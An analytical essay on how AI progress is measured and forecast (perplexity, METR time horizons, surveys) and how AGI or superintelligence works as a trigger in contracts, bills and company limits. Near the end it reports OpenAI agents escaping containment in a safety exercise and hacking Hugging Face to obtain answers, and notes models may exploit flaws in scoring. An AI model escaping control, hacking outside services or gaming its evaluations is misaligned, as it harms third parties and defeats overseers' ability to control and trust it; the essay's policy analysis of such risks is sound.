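Benchmarks change every year or two, so OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, prefers a measure that has stayed the same. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which he published in November 2026, shows how well the company's models have predicted text since GPT-3.5. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to reason, use tools and follow instructions. To measure the first stage, they show the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability p that it gave to each correct next token (a word or part of a word). The loss over N tokens is

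L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p

and perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI uses its own code as the test text. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki reports that the recent model began solving open problems in mathematics one after another, even though these improvements look small.

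OpenAI's plot shows loss falling much faster in 2026 than before. The change looks especially sharp because, as Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the newer tokens are longer, this could hide some of the progress made around 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

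Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared models' losses with their scores on the capabilities index, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on the index and GPT-4o scores 127. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1. So when loss falls faster, AI's abilities do not necessarily improve faster by the same amount.

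It is also not good evidence for the feedback loop. OpenAI attributes the fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, although AI has helped design its newest models. METR gives AI most of the credit at Anthropic. The two accounts don't contradict each other, since they concern different companies and different measures, but they show how hard it is to work out what caused an acceleration.

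Pachocki thinks people pay too much attention to AI replacing researchers at every stage of the work, and too little to what could happen if it became very good at one stage, the search for better pretraining methods. Better pretraining tends to give models new abilities that nobody planned, so an AI that specialized in this search could produce AI much more general than itself. He considers an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027, because AI's results in mathematics came just as suddenly.

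Mathematics may be a poor guide, however. A computer can check a formal proof without any experiment, but someone has to train a model to find out whether a training method works. Pachocki accepts that his field relies more on experiments, but he replies that its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and that an AI could find those without much more computing than people already use.

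### Research with a score and research without one

An agent that searches for better training methods may not need much judgement if it can measure whether each change worked. METR tested AI models on such a task, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly tuned version. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. At METR's estimate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought about 4%. METR calls the budget at which people become cheaper than a model the "expenditure horizon", and estimated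 it at $0 to $3,300 for these models. In METR's earlier tests, too, agents often solved simple, cheap tasks faster than people but fell behind as the tasks got harder.

METR stresses that its estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and models released since then are stronger. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AI models' ideas were usable but that many weren't very original.

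Choosing a research direction is a different skill. The AI Futures Project calls it research taste and requires it of its superhuman AI researcher. The speedrun tests little of it, because the goal is fixed and only the training method can change. Anthropic's speed-up does not show that AI has research taste either, since human researchers remained in control of the process, according to The Indian Express. In the first tests by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers rejected AI-written papers. This is more direct evidence about AI's research taste, though a paper can fail for reasons other than its choice of subject.

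A company could test this skill by showing a model pairs of unpublished research ideas that its staff had already tried, and asking which idea in each pair worked. It would need many pairs, because a model guessing at random would get at least 60 out of 100 right about once in 35 tests. If the company tested ten such models, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least one of them reached that score.

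### Whether more experiments can replace judgement

Human researchers often choose ideas that don't work. The speedrun contributors whom METR interviewed had spent most of their time on such ideas. If one in ten of a person's ideas worked but only one in fifty of an AI's did, the AI would need five times as many experiments per success. That would hardly matter on a speedrun where a test takes two minutes.

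Good judgement about which experiments to run matters more at the scale of a leading model. Some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, so a company has to test the promising ones on more of its computers. The cost of a fixed experiment falls about 4.5-fold a year if hardware and algorithms keep improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues give. Then, in a little over a year, an AI that wasted four experiments out of five would spend no more to get the same results than a person with good judgement spends now. But the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and if experiments have to grow with it, each wasted experiment will cost more every year.

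More experiments help only if someone can score the results, and scores can leave out what matters. In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known coding benchmark's automatic tests. A proposal for safety research is even harder to score. It may take years to learn whether it was the right thing to work on, and its value may depend on AI systems that don't exist yet, so trial and error can't replace judgement.

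AI that is good at research whose results can be scored but bad at choosing research directions would probably speed up work on lowering pretraining loss much more than work on keeping the resulting models under control. Similarly, Pachocki thinks AI will contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to allow all the acceleration that might be possible in pretraining. An AI company could therefore start making very rapid progress while its systems were still bad at choosing which safety research to do.

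Such systems would fail any definition of AGI that requires skilled judgement in every field, so a government or company waiting for AGI would not yet have acted. METR raised a similar problem in May 2026, when it objected that the argument in an Anthropic risk report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration at an earlier stage. By October, according to METR, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with people still directing the work.

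## What forecasts of AGI have measured

A government that plans to act when AGI arrives needs some idea of when that will be, and forecasters have offered dates from 2027 to the next century. A forecast is useful if someone can check it, if it stays informative as AI improves, and if the predicted event would give people a reason to act. Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI. Forecasts of specific abilities are easier to check, but the tests they rely on can stop being informative in little more than a year.

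### One survey, two dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reported a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when two milestones would be reached. The first was high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second was full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

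The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close, because an occupation consists of tasks and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. A similar gap appeared in the first survey of the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The date by which its 352 respondents gave full automation a 50% chance was 122 years away, much later than their date for machines that beat people at every task.

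*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review by researchers at the American policy institute RAND, suggests that full automation takes longer because employers also have to adopt the machines. But the survey question was about what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them. Perhaps "every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" makes people think of surgeons and plumbers.

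The dates are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between could reasonably have changed people's minds, but it is hard to see why it would move two nearly identical forecasts by such different amounts. A pension fund relying on the 2023 survey could plan around either date, depending on which forecast it used.

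The RAND researchers still described the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, so the most quoted expert forecast predates the first reasoning models.

### A question that events have answered

The Forecasting Research Institute published the first results from a regular panel of experts in November 2025. According to the RAND researchers, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, a prediction that people could still dispute well after that date. The panel also considered a more precise question, whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower.

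Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis by November 2026. Forecasters often grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 81% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

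This grade is crude because it would have been the same if AI had solved its first Millennium problem in 2039. It can't show whether any expert expected a solution within a year. Still, it distinguishes between the experts, which no question about AGI has done.

### Gaps in the methods

The RAND researchers describe eight definitions of AGI and related terms. Forecasters also differ on whether they are predicting when AI will reach a capability or when that capability will have an impact, so an AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

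Even if everyone shared a definition of AGI, nobody would know which forecasters to trust. No forecast of AGI has come due, and skill at short-term questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI. An older analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts.

Some forecasters use models instead of opinions. Ajeya Cotra built the best-known one for Open Philanthropy in 2020 to estimate when developers would have enough computing power to match the human brain. It put AGI at around 2050, and versions with newer data put it at about 2030. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that matching it would produce AGI. Few independent researchers have tried to reproduce such models or find errors in them.

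The RAND researchers rate trends in computing as a robust signal and specific dates as a weak one. They put more weight on the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models, which they treat as independent sources of evidence. These sources seem less independent than that, since survey respondents, traders and modellers follow the same news and often read one another's forecasts.

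The review also wrongly attributes Müller and Bostrom's easier standard, machines that do most professions as well as a typical person, to the 2023 survey in one passage. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the researchers checked and revised it.

### Metaculus's lists of tests

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids arguments over what AGI means by listing tests that a single system must pass. It has one question about the first "weakly general" AI system and another, with harder tests, about the first "general" system.

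| | "Weakly general" | "General" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on questions about what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
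| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
| Acting | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from instructions |

The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* had a median forecast of October 2027 in early 2025. The median later moved to June 2028, then to September 2027 by mid-2026. The median for the "general" system was about 2070 in 2020, according to RAND researchers. It was July 2032 in early 2025 and November 2030 in mid-2026.

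Both questions were still open in mid-2026, long after models had overtaken most students at school mathematics. Much of what remains on the easier list is awkward to test rather than difficult. The Loebner Prize no longer runs, and a developer whose model learned from much of the web would struggle to show that it had seen fewer than ten SAT papers. The forecast date therefore depends partly on when forecasters expect somebody to run the tests and announce the result. The "general" list does include a hard test, assembling the model Ferrari, because AI is still poor at precise physical work.

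These questions can be scored once they resolve, which is an advantage over the surveys, but they no longer track the abilities people argue about. GPT-6 Astra can learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical player, which is better evidence of general ability than playing one old Atari game. It is also unclear what anyone should do when a system passes. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected about three and a half years between a weakly general system and the first superintelligent one.

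### METR's time horizon

Other forecasters have replaced the list with a single number that rises over time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is the human working time required for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures it. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

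p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of completing it, and k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the time horizon.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

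METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and recently about every four. Understanding AI reports that it rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, METR's updated tests put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week.

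People can score forecasts of this number quickly. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours, about a working week. Less than two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that the forecast already felt much too conservative. The error came mostly from the doubling time. A horizon of five hours in November 2025 would reach 18 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and 48 hours if it doubled every four.

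METR had trouble keeping the measure informative. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR warned in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that even an expanded set was nearly saturated. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. METR marked every estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

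In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set of tasks includes much longer ones and some that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon had never covered such work, because a program had to be able to grade every task.

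In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also argues that METR timed too few people, drew them disproportionately from its own circles, and used tasks too tidy to show whether AI will replace workers. METR agrees about the tasks. The people it timed also lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day, so their times are probably too long. That inflates the time horizon, but inflating it by a constant factor wouldn't change how fast it doubles. Witkin's criticism therefore weakens the claim that AI can do a week's work more than the claim that it is improving quickly.

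### A test that lasted fourteen months

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath test, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch declared the test saturated.

If the odds of solving a problem rose at a steady rate over those 14 months, the best score took about nine months to go from 10% to 90%, the range in which a test separates models well. The best score on the older MMLU exam stayed in that range longer, rising from about 44% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 86% with GPT-4 in 2023.

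A forecast of when AI would pass 90% on Tier 4 was therefore easy to score but useful only briefly. It gave some indication of what came next, at least in mathematics, because AI proved the Riemann hypothesis within two months of the saturation, but it gave no indication of whether AI could design a useful test for METR.

The answers to Epoch's replacement problems couldn't leak, because nobody knew them. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI must give a computer-checkable proof or disproof of each one within a fixed budget. The earlier FrontierMath problems had raised doubts about leaks because OpenAI had paid for them and had access to most of the solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only later. The new set has no human baseline, so it measures progress in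 mathematics but not how AI compares with people.

### Forecasts that people can act on

In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. The RAND researchers therefore suggest planning for several possible futures and agreeing in advance on observations that would make planners reconsider. One is AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help. Another is AI that does more than half of AI research. Anthropic has drawn a similar line for itself, at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

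Such triggers are far more definite than AGI, but they still depend on the choice of tasks. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is one week and the horizon keeps doubling every four months, a model should reach three weeks about six months after Astra, in the spring of 2027. AI seems much further from that horizon on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

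By that measure, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research is around two or three hours, less than a tenth of METR's estimate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from data like these that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do, and that the gap is widening. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's staff used a mixture of models and METR tests the best ones. OpenAI's agents also did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they completed at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

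A government that adopted "several weeks of software work" as its threshold for action could find that AI had met it in METR's tests while OpenAI's agents still failed most tasks that take a person a day. It would have to decide beforehand which result counts. METR's figure is probably the better warning of what AI might do with well-defined goals, such as finding flaws in software. Results from real projects matter more when deciding whether to retrain workers, even if they arrive later.

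## AGI and superintelligence in contracts, laws and company limits

A contract or law has to specify which result counts, because someone may lose money or go to prison when a system meets its terms. Since 2019, AGI or superintelligence has appeared in a business partnership, a bill in the US Congress, a petition and a proposed agreement between AI companies. Such terms work as triggers only if people can tell when a system has met them, the parties can't easily manipulate the result, and action follows before harm occurs.

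### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and got a licence to its "pre-AGI" technologies. If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Until October 2025 OpenAI could decide on its own that it had reached AGI, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*, so its own decision could free it from its main partner.

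OpenAI and Microsoft didn't publish their contract's definition of AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) gives the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about outperforming people at most economically valuable work. But Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) cites a December 2024 report by the technology publication The Information, based on documents OpenAI had given its investors. According to that report, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

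The ability to generate $100 billion in profit is a poor definition of intelligence but a reasonable contract term. The term stopped OpenAI from cutting Microsoft off before the early investors could expect their full return. Profit is also easier to check than whether a system can do "most economically valuable work". But because the test didn't require OpenAI to have already earned the profit, the two companies could have ended up disagreeing over a forecast.

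In October 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement that requires an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. The agreement also reduced the consequences of a declaration.

| Period | Who decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI | What the decision would have ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, then the panel | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would have lapsed by 2030 anyway |
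| Since 27 April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

The panel would have stopped OpenAI from deciding by itself whether it had reached AGI, but the experts would still have had to apply a definition that outsiders couldn't read. The companies said in February 2026 that this definition hadn't changed, and they removed the AGI clause two months later.

Under the April terms, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, however capable they become. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own sales. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* traces the renegotiation to OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. In July, Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026)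 reported another revision, but the change it described, the end of Microsoft's exclusivity, was already part of the April deal.

### Reasons to declare AGI and reasons to avoid it

OpenAI never used the clause, but it still affected the negotiations. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times, adding that Microsoft no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. The vague trigger was useful to OpenAI as a threat because Microsoft couldn't be sure that a declaration of AGI would fail. Declaring AGI would have been riskier than threatening to, since Microsoft could have contested it and OpenAI still needed Microsoft's cloud.

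In August 2025, while the clause was in force, Sam Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", partly because people define it in different ways. He was right that definitions vary, but OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, depended on a definition of AGI. By the time Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, the clause was gone, and his statement had no effect on Microsoft's rights.

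Without the clause, a company's main reason to claim AGI is publicity. The Irish Times notes that OpenAI has an $852 billion valuation to justify and hopes to sell shares to the public. Investors may pay more for a company that seems to have reached a historic goal. A law that made it a crime to build AI that matches human abilities could reverse that incentive, because an executive who claimed to have done so would be giving prosecutors evidence. Companies would probably start stressing what their models can't do.

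### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and introduced it on 23 September. Congress has not passed the bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison.

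The sponsors' definition of superintelligence changed within those three weeks. The first summary of Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Most researchers would call that AGI. Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that current models have general intelligence, would presumably say that such systems already exist. So the summary arguably covered the product that OpenAI launched that day.

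Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that by 23 September the sponsors defined superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". This is a higher threshold, but the definition doesn't say whether the humans are typical adults or leading experts, or how to count domains, so a prosecutor and a company could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the company had broken the law. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. Nobody can test that capability directly, so a court would have to infer it from narrower abilities.

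The Act also bans systems that show any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

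Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that existing systems already have these traits. Its best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who say in a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* that AI models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the traits, with criminal penalties for reckless as well as deliberate violations.

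The sponsors could answer that they want to stop what leading companies are doing now, and that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities so that companies could keep the rest of a model. A developer might remove a model's knowledge of viruses, but removing its ability to speed up AI research would largely mean removing its ability to write good code. Deception is a worse trigger for the ban, because even a weak chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. Read literally, the ban would cover ordinary people with an old model on their laptops.

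A numerical threshold in the Act would help, though less than one might expect. If the Act defined "greatly accelerate" as doubling the pace of AI progress, Anthropic would fall just short by METR's estimate, which found that the company's progress had sped up 1.9-fold, mostly because of AI. But the margin of error extends well past a doubling, and such estimates depend on internal data that a company could withhold. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, but Reason notes that the existing Act uses that phrase only once and doesn't define it.

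President Trump has made the term "superintelligence" harder to use in law. In September he told the United Nations that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and that US government documents would say "super intelligence" instead. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he described as "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The accord covers advanced AI in general. If Congress banned "superintelligence" while federal agencies used the word for any AI, the scope of the ban would depend entirely on how the law defined the word.

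### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, set a much higher bar in its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes the petition's definition of superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

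Astra isn't superintelligent by this definition because it has no lasting memory. A later system could share that weakness and still be better than any human at hacking and weapons design. The definition suits a petition, whose signatories need to agree on what they fear but don't need to identify when it arrives. A law that used the same definition might keep a dangerous system legal because of a single lasting weakness.

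A March 2026 draft bill from Bernie Sanders' Senate office (2026) cites the petition's demand for a prohibition, but would instead impose a moratorium on building new AI data centres. Inspectors can identify a data centre without having to define intelligence. However, the moratorium would also block data centres that companies want for harmless uses, and would still let companies train better models in existing ones.

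### OpenAI's proposed limits

Before its 2026 proposal, OpenAI had suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that leading developers might agree to cap how fast AI capability grows each year, and that an international authority might inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power.

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies commit to limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they can better understand and monitor AI. He suggested that, for example, a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning might justify going further (International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026).

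Altman and Brockman developed the idea on 30 November in an essay called "People must remain in control of the future". They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Their reason is that even an AI with the right values could escape human control if people no longer understood it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They add that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control.

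Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Its large advantage is that companies can calculate it during training, before the model has done anything, whereas they can measure hacking skill only once the model has some. But perplexity has no human reference point, so OpenAI's published figures don't show how far its models are above or below a person. A perplexity-based limit on how much AI may exceed people would need a second measurement linking perplexity to human performance.

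The essay also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a different plan a few hours earlier. He wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed outside testers block the training or release of a model. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

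### Kaplan's objections

Amodei called perplexity a step towards a common measure of capability. His colleague Jared Kaplan was more critical on 4 December, when he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on better ones.

Kaplan mainly objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A limit on perplexity would have applied equally to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, although o1's later training made it far more capable. Altman and Brockman partly anticipated this by proposing to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but then the limit would depend largely on those other evaluations.

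He also considers the measure easy to game. For example, if a company made its tokens 25% longer and the model predicted each character as well as before, the loss per token would rise from 0.76 to 0.95, and OpenAI's recent model would appear to be between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Measuring the loss per character would prevent this. Companies could still choose a text that gives them a favorable result, so an outside body would need to keep a secret text and run every company's models on it.

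Kaplan's remaining objection is harder to fix. Companies that reached a perplexity limit could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, and the limit would push them to do so. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Reinforcement learning could undermine that purpose, because a model trained to earn good scores may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring.

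### Observing the trigger in time

Limits on computing power are a useful comparison for the contracts, laws and company limits that refer to AGI or superintelligence. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make companies submit models for government testing once the models crossed such a limit.

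| Trigger | Can people observe it? | Can a company game it? | Does it come before the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion of profit | Partly, because "ability" requires a forecast | Yes, by changing its spending or its forecast | No, since profit follows widespread use |
| Superintelligence in the Act | Only after agreeing which people and domains count | Yes, by leaving abilities untested | Too late for harms that need only one ability |
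| Precursor traits in the Act | Hacking, yes; faster research, only with internal data | Yes, if it controls the data | For some traits, existing models are already past it |
| The 2025 Statement | Only by comparison with the best people at nearly everything | Yes, by leaving one weakness in place | Probably not |
| Perplexity | Yes, during training, but only inside the company | Yes, through tokens, test text and later training | Possibly, but nobody knows which value is dangerous |
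| Computing power | Yes, from chips and electricity | Partly, by using more efficient methods | Yes, but many harmless models also cross it |

In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders' Senate office, states that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The agents were not superintelligent by the Statement's definition, and OpenAI hadn't released the system to the public, so a rule that applied only to superintelligence or only at release would not have applied. A ban on systems that can hack would have, but only if someone had tested for that ability before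 the exercise began.

Computing power and perplexity are the earliest measures available, but they are weak guides to what a model will do. Tests of hacking or weapons design are much better guides, but they are expensive and companies could run them too late. Regulators could use computing power to decide which models outsiders must examine during training, and the hacking and weapons tests to decide whether training may continue. A fixed limit on computing power would need regular revision. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer could match this year's borderline model next year with a third of the computing and avoid outside examination.
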